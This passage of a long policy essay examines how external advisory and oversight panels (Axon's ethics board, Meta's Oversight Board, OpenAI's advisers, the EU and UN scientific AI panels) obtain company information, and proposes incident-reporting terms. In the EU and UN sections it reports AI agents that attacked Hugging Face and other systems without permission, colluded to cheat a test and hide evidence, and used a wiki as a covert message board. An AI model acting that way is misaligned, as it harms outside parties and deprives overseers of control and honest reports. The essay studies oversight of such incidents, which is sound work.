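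The clearest loss from the resignations was the members' "unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were thinking about producing. The new council advises on a limited number of products each year, and an Axon executive vice president leads it, though the company calls it independent. The Markup could not find any public reports from the council or a copy of its operating principles. Axon declined to make the council's members available for interviews and did not directly answer whether they were advising on the drones. When members resign to protest against poor information, their replacements may get less information and be less free to discuss it.

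Resigning freed the nine to publish. They had just begun a public report when Axon made its announcement, and they finished it with the Policing Project the following January. The Jubitz Family Foundation, an investor that promotes nonviolence, also cited Axon's failure to seek meaningful input from the board in a shareholder proposal to stop the development of the drones.

### Resigning over an incident

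All of this depended on the members knowing what Axon intended to do. They had spent a year on the subject, Axon had announced its plan publicly, and they could point to a written commitment that the company had ignored. Council members have none of these advantages when a company keeps an incident to itself.

A member who merely suspects that the company is holding something back is in an awkward position. She can resign, but she can't describe what is missing, and the company can reply that she misunderstood or that the matter was outside her remit. If she stays, she might learn more. If she stays for years and learns nothing, her name continues to reassure the public. I don't think there is a general answer to this, 

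but a written promise to report incidents would make the choice easier, because she could compare it with whatever later became public.

OpenAI's council had no such promise to cite in the adult mode dispute. The public learned from press coverage that council members had objected and that the age prediction had performed badly. OpenAI responded with explanations, but no change to the council's rights was reported. Such coverage also depends on someone being willing to talk, possibly in breach of a confidentiality agreement, and a company may tell its advisers less after the press reports on their meetings.

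Some of Axon's former advisers concluded that companies' own boards were not enough on their own. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics was important but that "law needs to be a backstop". Max Isaacs, a Policing Project lawyer who had worked with the board, thought the public's reliance on companies to set up such bodies was itself a problem.

### The mathematicians' terms

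A group of mathematicians got better terms from OpenAI in September 2026. The company had approached some of them about an external advisory board. With its agreement, they instead created an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, credits OpenAI with forming the group, but the members say they formed it themselves, a difference that affects who controls it.

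AGMAI has nine unpaid members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts the group and provides technical, legal and communications support. The members plan to publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company whose models are likely to have a significant impact on mathematics. OpenAI accepts that the group may offer unsolicited advice, comment publicly on OpenAI's effect on mathematics, and change its own membership without OpenAI's agreement.

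OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* claims that an internal model has resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and the company wants the group's advice on how to release the results. The group is not a safety panel, and this first task does not involve incidents, but its terms show that OpenAI can work with advisers who are free to criticise it. If the well-being council had had the same freedom, its members could have objected to adult mode under their own names, and the public would not have had to learn of their objections from anonymous sources.

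The mathematicians probably had more bargaining power. Nearly 8,000 of their colleagues had endorsed a statement criticising how AI companies handle mathematics, and OpenAI's approach was a response to it. They also depend less on the company for evidence. Any competent mathematician can check a proof once OpenAI publishes it, and the company released its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in a form that software can verify. Psychologists can't check claims about distressed users this way because OpenAI holds the conversations, so the well-being council's freedom to comment would be much less useful without access to data.

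AGMAI's terms have limits too. Rai reports that the group will not advise OpenAI on how quickly to advance its internal mathematical research, which is one of the more important questions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Martin Hairer (2026), a member, admitted that AI companies could ignore the group or use its statements for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because he thought mathematicians who refused to give advice could hardly complain about the companies' conduct afterwards. Jerome Buzzi, replying to the post, doubted that advising AI companies was a good use of anyone's energy. He argued that if OpenAI had cared about academic standards, it could easily have hired mathematicians to help it meet them.

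Hairer also wrote that members had signed nothing restricting their public statements, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". He did not say what those requirements cover. They could cover as little as an unpublished proof, but if they cover everything OpenAI tells the group, members who discover that the company has withheld something important may be unable to say publicly what it was.

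## Meta's Oversight Board and the cross-check programme

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In October 2021 the Board publicly concluded that the company, then called Facebook, had not been fully forthcoming with it about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before the company would remove them. Although this precedent comes from content moderation and involved no AI accident, it is useful here because both sides published a good deal about what the Board asked, what the company told it and what the Board learned later.

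### The Board's money and powers

Meta pays for the Board through a separate body, the Oversight Board Trust. In July 2022 it approved $150 million for the trust to cover three years (Meta, 2022). Funding the Board several years in advance makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome decision immediately, though the Board still needs Meta to renew the money eventually.

The Board has its own full-time staff, and five of its members sit on each case. They can overturn the company's decision on an individual post, and the company must comply. They can only make recommendations on wider policy, but the company must answer these publicly. It had 30 days to do so until February 2022, when a change to the Board's bylaws extended the limit to 60. By the end of June 2021, users had submitted about 524,000 appeals and the Board had decided 11 cases, eight of them against Facebook.

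The Board can ask the company questions about a case but cannot force it to answer. In the case on Donald Trump's account, Facebook argued that some of the information requested "was not reasonably required", according to The Independent's *These are the questions Facebook refused to answer about Donald Trump’s ban*. The Oversight Board also reported that in late 2020 Facebook's lawyers took several weeks longer than agreed to confirm that the Board could hear one appeal. The lawyers found no legal obstacle, but the delay stopped the case from going further.

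### How cross-check worked

When Facebook's software or a moderator decided that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, the company normally removed it or put a warning over it. If the author was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up while more people reviewed it, starting with a regional team and then a more senior group called the Early Response Team. Difficult cases could then go to policy, legal and communications staff, and finally to the company's leaders.

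Facebook removed a post only after at least three reviews had found a violation. If any reviewer found none, the process ended and the post stayed up.

Meta's extra reviews addressed a real problem. The company made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, so even 99% accuracy would have produced a million mistakes daily. Facebook's usual example was a journalist in a war zone whose report on an armed group might look like support for it. But the reviews were slow. According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, a final decision on a listed user's post took more than five days on average, about 12 days in the United States, and 222 days in one case. Meta told the Board that most views of a post come soon after it is published, so removing it a week later prevents little of the harm.

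### What Facebook told the Board about Trump's account

Facebook suspended Trump's accounts on 7 January 2021 and asked the Board to review the decision and advise on how to treat political leaders' accounts in general. It did not mention cross-check, although the Board later believed that many of those leaders were on the programme's lists.

The Board heard about the programme in this case only because it asked whether Trump's page or account had gone through ordinary moderation. Facebook replied that it gave some "high profile" accounts an additional review to reduce errors, which was consistent with a description the company had published in 2018 after an earlier leak.

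According to the summary of *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR*, the Oversight Board upheld the suspension in May 2021 but objected to its indefinite length. The Board also recommended that Facebook explain how it chose accounts for cross-check and publish the programme's error rates alongside those of ordinary moderation. Facebook claimed to be "implementing fully" the first recommendation, and added a short description of cross-check to its website. It declined to publish error rates, saying that it had no system for making the comparison and that its accuracy checks were not designed for the "small number of decisions" made through cross-check.

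Facebook also refused outright to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions in the case. One was whether it had studied how its design choices related to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. Another was whether politicians or their staff had contacted it about the suspension. These refusals were frustrating, but the Board knew what was missing and could tell the public. The Board had received an answer about cross-check, however, and had little reason to suspect it was incomplete.

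### The leaked files

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published an article about the cross-check programme, based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had taken from the company. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program* notes that people outside Facebook already knew such a programme existed, but not how large it was. The Journal reported that it covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, and that some of them got 24 hours to delete a violating post and avoid a penalty. An internal review in 2019 had found that nobody looked at up to 90% of the reports against these accounts.

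In the most striking case, the Journal reported that the Brazilian footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person without consent. The video stayed up for more than a day and, according to an internal review, was viewed 56 million times before Facebook took it down. The company later blamed the delay on a backlog of reviews.

Facebook disputed some of the leaked figures, saying that the informal analysis of individual cases behind them fell short of its usual standards. It told the Board that cross-check moderators now reviewed 84% of listed users' posts that had been reported or automatically flagged.

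The Board publicly demanded an explanation on 21 September and got a briefing the next day. A week after the demand, Clegg (2021), Facebook's president of global affairs, asked the Board for a formal opinion on the programme in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*. He described the request as proactive, although the Board had already asked for more.

On 21 October the Oversight Board accepted the request and published its first transparency reports. It called Facebook's failure to mention cross-check in the Trump referral "not acceptable" and found that the company had sometimes provided incomplete information or none. The Board did not adopt Haugen's earlier accusation that the company had repeatedly lied to it.

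### Accurate answers that misled

Facebook's phrase "small number of decisions" was numerically defensible. Facebook told the Board that it completed fewer than 10,000 cross-check reviews a day on average, which is less than one in 10,000 of its 100 million daily enforcement attempts. But the Board wanted to know how Facebook treated powerful people, so it needed to know how many users were on the lists and how many people saw their posts. Facebook later conceded that it should not have used the phrase, and that the phrase could come across as misleading.

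Facebook's description of an "additional review" had a similar fault. Many posts got one, but the company didn't mention that others never did and stayed up. In September, Clegg cited the description Facebook had added to its website as proof that the company had carried out one of the Board's recommendations. The Board replied three weeks later that the description gave "no meaningful transparency" on how the company chose accounts, which was the point of the recommendation.

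At the September briefing, Facebook also denied "whitelisting", which it defined as exempting accounts from its rules. During the formal inquiry, Meta disclosed that it applied about a thousand "technical corrections" a day, each of which automatically stopped it from enforcing one rule against one account. Because each correction was this narrow, the earlier denial may have been accurate under the company's own definition, but the Board regarded the corrections as a whitelist. Meta also admitted that different teams had sometimes given one account several corrections, which together blocked many kinds of enforcement.

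The published record makes it hard to tell whether anyone intended to mislead the Board. Facebook could have misled it just by answering each question literally, because the Board didn't know enough to ask better ones. In October 2021 the company promised to provide the wider context of cases from then on. The promise was sensible, although Facebook's staff would still decide what context was relevant.

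### What the formal inquiry obtained

The Board published its opinion on 6 December 2022, more than 13 months after accepting the request. Meta had taken months to answer some of the Board's questions. The Board had repeatedly asked for the list of users guaranteed extra review, but Meta refused, citing privacy law, even though the Board had legal advice that the company could reduce the privacy risk and disclose much more.

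Almost five months after the first request, Meta supplied a list with the names removed. It gave the type of account, any country and language the user had selected, and whether Meta considered the user a "civic" figure or a business partner. A quarter of the Instagram accounts were listed with no specific country or language and neither label. The Board therefore couldn't check whether journalists and dissidents in a given country had the same protection as the officials they wrote about.

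The inquiry produced much new information. Depending on the period, between 30% and 90% of the listed users' posts turned out not to break the rules after all, so in some periods most of the posts that cross-check kept online were violations. The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists but only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. Meta also revealed that in May and June 2022 an average of 35% of the content in cross-check could not be escalated to the Board, so some important cases could not reach the body investigating the programme.

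The Board concluded that cross-check served business interests more directly than human rights. Meta had a team to make sure eligible government officials were on the lists but no comprehensive system for finding journalists or human rights defenders. The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta separate users protected for their public importance from those protected for commercial reasons, hide the most serious suspected violations during review, and allow outside audits.

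In March 2023 Meta announced on Clegg's page that it would carry out 11 of the recommendations fully and 15 partly, was still assessing one, and had rejected five. That is a substantial response to a body that can't enforce its policy advice, though "partly" can cover anything from a near-complete reform to a token one. Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) credited the Board with directness but argued that the Board's own structure repeated some of the design choices it had criticised in cross-check.

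### How much the leak helped

The leak gave the Board some of the information it had lacked: the programme's approximate size, evidence that Facebook's own staff had criticised it, and the Neymar case. It also put public pressure on Facebook, which in the spring had refused to provide error rates and had offered a short web page. In the autumn the company agreed to share the leaked documents with the Board and answer further questions.

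But the files described an older version of cross-check, so the Board still had to ask Meta for almost everything it needed to judge the programme as it then stood, including review times and the makeup of the lists. In 2021 Meta had begun adding a second route, in which an algorithm selected posts for extra review regardless of who wrote them, and the Board had to rely on the company to explain it. Even in the Neymar case, the Board needed Meta to confirm that removing the content had been the only penalty, when the normal penalty would have been to disable his account.

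In May 2021 the Board recommended that Facebook compare cross-check's error rates with those of ordinary moderation. By December 2022 Meta had still not shown that it tracked this. It may never have collected the data, in which case no one could have leaked it and a right to ask questions would have been of little use.

In the statement quoted in Tech Newsday's *Facebook Makes Some Message Boards Private To Stop Leaks* (2021), Facebook also argued that leaks made its teams less effective and hurt morale, and that they could put employees working on sensitive subjects at risk and lead people to misunderstand complex topics. These are reasonable concerns, particularly the one about employees' safety. The company responded by restricting access to internal discussion groups on subjects such as platform safety and election integrity, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access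 to some internal discussion groups*. It told The Verge that it had been planning the change for months.

The restrictions may have prevented further leaks, but they also left fewer employees able to see the safety discussions and notice if the company gave the Board an incomplete answer. The disputed leak at OpenAI could have a similar effect if the company responds by limiting what its safety staff can read.

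### How often the company answered

The Board has published counts of its questions and the company's answers. The Week's *Facebook declined to answer some of its own oversight board's questions* quotes the totals from the Trump decision, and the figure for full answers in that case is derived from them.

| Questions about | Asked | Answered fully | Answered partly | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
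| Trump's account | 46 | 37 (80%) | 2 | 7 |
| All decisions published by June 2021, including Trump's | 156 | 130 (83%) | 12 | 14 |
| The cross-check opinion | 74 | 58 (78%) | 11 | 5 |

The company fully answered about four in five questions. This rate counts every question equally, so a refusal to provide the user list lowers it no more than a refusal to clarify a minor detail. It also doesn't measure delay. Facebook's reply about Trump's account presumably counted as an answer, although it left out most of what the Board later considered important. A panel that publishes such figures would do well to list the unanswered questions too, and to correct the count when an answer proves incomplete.

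These figures date from 2021 and 2022 and do not show what access the Board has today. The review of listed users continued after the opinion, and Meta renamed it Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024. Whether the Board now gets fuller answers about it would depend largely on how well Meta has kept its 2021 promise to provide the wider context without being asked.

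## The scientific panels of the European Union and the United Nations

Unlike Meta, which set up and funded the board that questioned it about cross-check, AI companies don't appoint the members of the European Union's or the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. But both panels need information that only the companies hold. The EU panel can ask the European Commission to demand company records, though the Commission can refuse. The UN panel has no legal way to obtain company records, and it appears to have written its September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face attack from published evidence.

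### How the EU panel gets company records

The EU panel has 60 independent experts who support the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the panel warns the office about systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. It also helps the office develop tests and advises it on which models need the strictest rules.

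Under Article 91, the panel can send the Commission a reasoned request for information it needs for its work. Its experts cannot demand logs directly from a company such as OpenAI. If the Commission considers the request necessary and proportionate, it may require the company to answer. The company then risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, which gives it a stronger reason to answer fully than Facebook had when the Oversight Board asked about cross-check.

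The experts have to justify a request before they know what the records contain. METR discovered that OpenAI's first transcripts were incomplete only because it could compare them with the agents' message board. An expert who has read only a company's summary may not know enough to make a convincing case for seeing more.

The panel's other tool, the qualified alert, is easier to use without a company's help. Article 90 allows an alert when the panel suspects a concrete risk at Union level or when a model seems to meet the conditions for the strictest rules. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts, which can include facts the panel has gathered itself. The panel could therefore base an alert on METR's published report.

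The Commission does not have to act on an alert. If it does, it can request documents or evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. It can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. Those members would probably see more than the panel could in any other way, but they would be working for the Commission, which would decide what to examine.

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the Commission's evaluation unit at 36. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's intermittent oversight suits agents poorly because they act continuously and with little supervision. They also doubt that governments can easily pay for the expertise this work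 requires. A panel of 60 specialists provides some of that expertise, but AI Office staff still have to process the panel's requests.

### From the company to the panel

Article 55 of the Act requires the providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice makes this more precise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed it. The first report is due within:

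- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The table applies these rules to the Hugging Face attack, assuming it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

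| Step | Time limit in the Act or the code | What could delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI realises that its agents were involved | None; this happened on 20 July | Nobody notices, or nobody understands an alert |
| OpenAI sends the AI Office a first report | Five days, so by 25 July | The company decides that the event was not serious enough or that the Act does not cover the model |
| OpenAI sends updates and a final report | Updates at least every four weeks; the final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | The company still does not know what happened, or redacts parts of the report |
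| The panel receives the report | None | The AI Office has no duty to forward it |
| The panel asks for more records | None for the Commission's decision; if it agrees, it sets the company a deadline | The Commission refuses, or trade secrets limit what the experts may see |
| The panel issues a qualified alert | None | Too few members vote for it |
| The Commission responds | None | It decides not to act |

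The five-day deadline would have made little difference here, because OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. The later reports could have been more useful, because an update four weeks after the first report would have reached the AI Office a few days before OpenAI published its detailed reconstruction on 26 August. But the deadlines cover only the company's reports to the AI Office, so a company could meet them all while the panel learned about the incident from the news.

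Whether the Act covers this attack is also debatable. It applies to companies that place models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, so OpenAI could not easily argue that the whole event fell outside the law. The Act would be harder to apply to a similar attack by research models alone.

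Near misses are less likely to reach the AI Office. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the code mentions them three times and the Act never does. Companies that sign the code have to consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and in some cases when they reassess their safety framework or update the report on a model. They don't have to report each one separately to the AI Office, so the panel might see a revised risk assessment without learning about the event that prompted it.

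### Objections to the draft rules

The Commission needed a further regulation to set up the panel and consulted on a draft in late 2024. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, welcomed the draft's emphasis on independence but thought it gave the AI Office too much freedom to ignore the panel. In ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak objected that the office could refuse the experts' requests for documents, had no deadline to answer them, and had no duty to publish its decisions. He wanted a maximum response time and a web page listing each decision and the reasons for it.

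Shrishak also wanted to delete the draft's references to trade secrets, because EU law already binds the panel's members to professional secrecy. This is a good argument, since a company can describe almost any detail of a model's training as a trade secret. But many AI experts move between universities and companies, and an expert who has studied one developer's unreleased model might later work for a rival. Shrishak was also concerned that the draft required members to have no conflicts of interest, yet told the panel's chair to consider "possible conflicts" when assigning work.

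The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, focused on how the panel would reach and publish its decisions. The draft required a qualified majority for an alert. The institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) proposed a simple majority instead, or 31 votes if all 60 members took part. It argued that an alert doesn't automatically lead to stricter rules for a model, so a high threshold would only make warnings slower and rarer. A higher threshold would give each alert more authority and might make it harder for the AI Office to dismiss. Still, an alert delayed by disagreement among the experts is probably worse than one the office investigates and drops.

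The institute also asked that alerts be published without naming the model or its provider, and that the AI Office publish a summary of its response to each one. It accepted that only the experts preparing a document should see the company's records. Their access would end 30 days after the task was finished, unless an extension was necessary.

Under this restriction, a handful of experts might read the logs, while dozens of others would have to rely on their colleagues' description of them when voting on an alert. That description would at least come from independent experts instead of the company, but nobody else on the panel could search the records for anything those experts missed.

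The two organisations were criticising proposals, before the Commission adopted the regulation in March 2025. Their comments are most useful for identifying where the panel's work could stall. By late November 2026 there was no public sign that the panel had asked the AI Office for records, or that the Office had refused it any.

### OpenAI's report to the Commission

Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent the Commission a serious incident report about the German wiki that agents had used as a message board. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the episode two days earlier. Regnier said that the Commission was examining the report and that such reports were "not just a tick-box". He did not say which rule OpenAI had filed it under or when it had arrived, so it is unknown how long OpenAI took to notify the Commission. Neither side appears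 to have announced a separate report about Hugging Face.

Hennis, who writes for a company that sells compliance training, doubts that the law required OpenAI to report the wiki. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and messages on a dormant website are hard to call serious property damage. He suggests that OpenAI may have filed anyway because the code states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and because it had just promised to disclose more. If he is right, the code led OpenAI to report something it could have kept private. But if outside researchers had exposed the wiki before the report arrived, OpenAI gave up very little by filing it.

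Under the code, companies may also monitor public forums and social media for signs of how people use their models, which could help them find such an episode sooner. It is unclear whether OpenAI was monitoring public sites when its agents took over the wiki, which is one of the first things an expert reading its report would want to know.

In late August the Commission then sent requests for information about safety and security measures to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and by 11 October it was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies, and a request does not mean that it suspects a violation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, mentioned the panel's recommendations as part of the Commission's approach. So the panel has some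 influence on how the Commission supervises companies, but this doesn't show that its members have read the replies.

The AI Office was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about how far the Act applied. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November.

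None of this shows that the panel has seen any of OpenAI's incident reports, and there is no public sign of a qualified alert. Its leaders have had some contact with the AI Office's work on incidents. On 16 November the office gave the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents businesses and civil society, an overview of recent developments, including incidents. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, took part in the next agenda item. A week later the whole panel held its second regular meeting and its first in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That was four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The panel may have discussed the attack online before then, or sent an alert that wasn't published, but outsiders can't tell.

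### The UN panel's brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its findings on the attack much sooner. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist. The panel reports on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI but does not tell governments what to do. On 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's disclosure, it released *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, its first short report on a single subject.

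The panel based the brief on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The brief does not list unpublished company records among its sources. One of the companies may have answered questions informally, but nothing suggests that the panel had the same access as METR. It therefore relied on METR for much of what an outsider could not get from the companies. News reports cite numbers of agents and messages from the brief, and these match METR's.

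The brief describes events from May to July, but METR's investigation formally covered only those from 26 June onward. The panel presumably had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier weeks, and of the decisions to let the tests continue and later to restart them, which METR's agreement with OpenAI had excluded. A second scientific body had now examined the attack, but no one had independently checked why OpenAI's staff made those decisions.

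The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. In the panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio says three conditions could lead to it. A system must have a goal that conflicts with what people want, be capable enough to pursue that goal, and work in an environment that lets it do so. He says all three occurred together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

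The panel considers this worse than ordinary error, for reasons given in a passage of its brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. When a system makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge or skill, its developers can often fix them by making it more competent. But if it is pursuing the wrong goal, better planning can make it more effective at doing what nobody wanted. The panel places OpenAI's agents among the systems pursuing the wrong goal because they worked together to cheat on a test and hide the evidence.

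The panel's most immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping pace with what models could do. A more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide that they had done so. Stopping these agents therefore does not show that people could stop more capable ones. The panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but presented them as options and made no recommendations.

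The brief separates what happened in 2026 from what might happen with more capable agents, and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It notes that some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as very unlikely, and states that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

The panel's claims about motive need more caution. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the brief described some agents as choosing to "sacrifice" themselves for the group. Anyone who describes the agents' motives from METR's published report relies on AI assistants' readings of the transcripts, which are sometimes mistaken, and can't check those readings against the transcripts.

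### Criticism of the brief

Three researchers on AI and society, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), gave the fullest criticism in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They asked why the panel had begun with this incident and why it had treated the attack as a new kind of risk specific to agents. They saw it as a familiar failure of secure design and corporate oversight that happened to involve agents.

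The panel probably chose the attack in large part because of the available evidence. Two companies had described it publicly, and METR had read OpenAI's internal records of it. Few other AI incidents were so well documented. But a panel that can study only what others publish will tend to choose incidents that companies have disclosed and outsiders have already investigated. ChatGPT's effects on distressed users may matter just as much, but the panel would have found it much harder to write a comparable brief about them because OpenAI holds the conversations.

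The researchers' second complaint was that the panel had blamed the model for decisions that people made. They argued that the system worked as designed, because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical result. This usefully corrects any account in which the agents simply went rogue, and it fits METR's finding that impossible tasks gave agents a strong incentive to look for workarounds.

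The panel uses "misalignment" for behaviour that conflicts with people's intentions. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company, so the attack qualifies even if OpenAI's design made it likely. The panel also identified weaknesses in the company's network isolation, password handling, monitoring and response. The critics have a stronger case when they object to the panel's emphasis, because it treated those failures as the less serious of its two lessons and concentrated on alignment and technical controls.

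Tucker and colleagues also objected to the panel's language. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but elsewhere it compares the agents' reasoning to a pattern from human psychology. They argue that an agent's messages and written reasoning show only which text was plausible given its training and the context. They are right that such text cannot be taken as a confession, but their argument matters less for findings based on what agents did, such as how many joined the attack.

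Finally, the researchers wanted more attention to legal liability. The brief mentions lawsuits as an established way to make companies pay for unsafe activity, but warns that it can be difficult to prove what caused a harm or decide what counts as reasonable care. The critics thought corporate liability was already reason enough to act, without any contested claims about catastrophe. But a court would need to know what OpenAI's managers knew and when, which the public evidence does not establish. A lawsuit could help uncover the relevant records, since a court, unlike the UN panel, can order a company to produce them.

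There is no sign that the panel has replied to this article. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had strongly supported the brief when it appeared and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it. More contact with the companies might give the panel better information, but would also make its independence from them more important.

### The UN panel's own transparency

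The panel's independence was in dispute before the brief. In July, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) examined the panel's first publication, a general assessment of AI. The panel had named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but had not published the amounts, any conditions attached to the money, or declarations of its members' individual interests. Tucker and colleagues said that this was not evidence of undue influence, but that readers could not rule it out.

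They also noticed that the panel had warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them without explaining how it corrected for this. The September brief was better in this respect because it could draw on METR's investigation, though METR had depended on OpenAI for records.

The July critics asked for public declarations of interest, a standing committee on conflicts, and published records of how members reach conclusions and handle disagreement. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its members' declarations, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the AI panel, so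 she did not oppose having one.

The critics had also asked whether governments could edit the panel's findings. The September press release answers much of this question, though it does not mention the critics. It states that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval and that the secretariat, which a UN office coordinates, does not direct the panel's scientific work.

Ahmed (2026) sharpened the dispute over money four days after the brief, alleging in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. An acknowledged conflict does not show that anyone changed a finding, but readers cannot judge how serious it is without individual declarations or the size of each donation. The AI Act sets a stricter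 rule for the EU panel by requiring its experts' declarations of interest to be public.

### A legal route compared with published evidence

The UN panel relied on published evidence, which let it work quickly. It needed nobody's permission to use METR's report and released its brief 26 days after that report appeared. Readers can also compare many of the brief's claims with the sources. The EU panel has to persuade the Commission, which then has to wait for the company, and the panel's experts may be unable to publish what they learn.

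The UN panel can't examine an incident that a company has kept quiet. The panel noted in its brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Three days after the brief appeared, Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach, which was further evidence of agents entering outside systems without permission. OpenAI already had a written record of the breach when the brief was published. The panel plans to publish updated versions of the brief and can add such cases once somebody makes them public.

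The EU panel could in principle learn of an incident like this first, if the company recognised it and reported it confidentially to the AI Office, and the office shared the information with the panel. If the incident happened outside Europe, the company might reasonably conclude that it did not have to report it.

The two panels could combine their strengths. The EU panel may use public information in a qualified alert, so its members could cite the UN brief and METR's report as grounds for one. The Commission could then ask OpenAI why its staff let the tests continue and later restarted them. If OpenAI gave an incomplete answer, it could face a fine.

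## Arrangements that give panels better access

A company can keep its outside panel better informed without a new law by signing an agreement that sets out what it will tell the panel, how soon, and what the panel may do next. Ten terms matter most, and each addresses a failure that has happened at OpenAI, Axon or Meta.

### Triggers, deadlines and records

The agreement first has to define which events require notice. OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki partly because it didn't consider the episode a security incident. A better trigger would depend on what the system did, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The October guidance from three US agencies has usable wording. It covers uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls and, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, near misses that could foreseeably have led to such an incident. Its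 examples of incidents include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders.

That wording leaves out actions caused by an attacker, for instance through commands hidden in a web page that the agent reads, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. A panel should hear about those cases too. A mental health council needs a different trigger, because a chatbot can harm a distressed user without exceeding its authority. OpenAI could agree to tell its council about every death or serious injury that someone plausibly links to ChatGPT. Broad triggers produce many reports, so the company could report severe events one at a time and send the rest as a monthly list.

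The deadline should also run from when any employee or contractor first suspects a reportable event, or when an outsider reports one. OpenAI took at least 29 days after writing up the Medicare breach to tell Services Australia about it. In the invented case of the agent that opened another firm's database, an engineer worked out what had happened on day 14, and the expert council heard about it on day 51. If the company had been given three days from the first suspicion, the council would have heard by day 17.

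The rule should cover contractors because they sometimes run the tests. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

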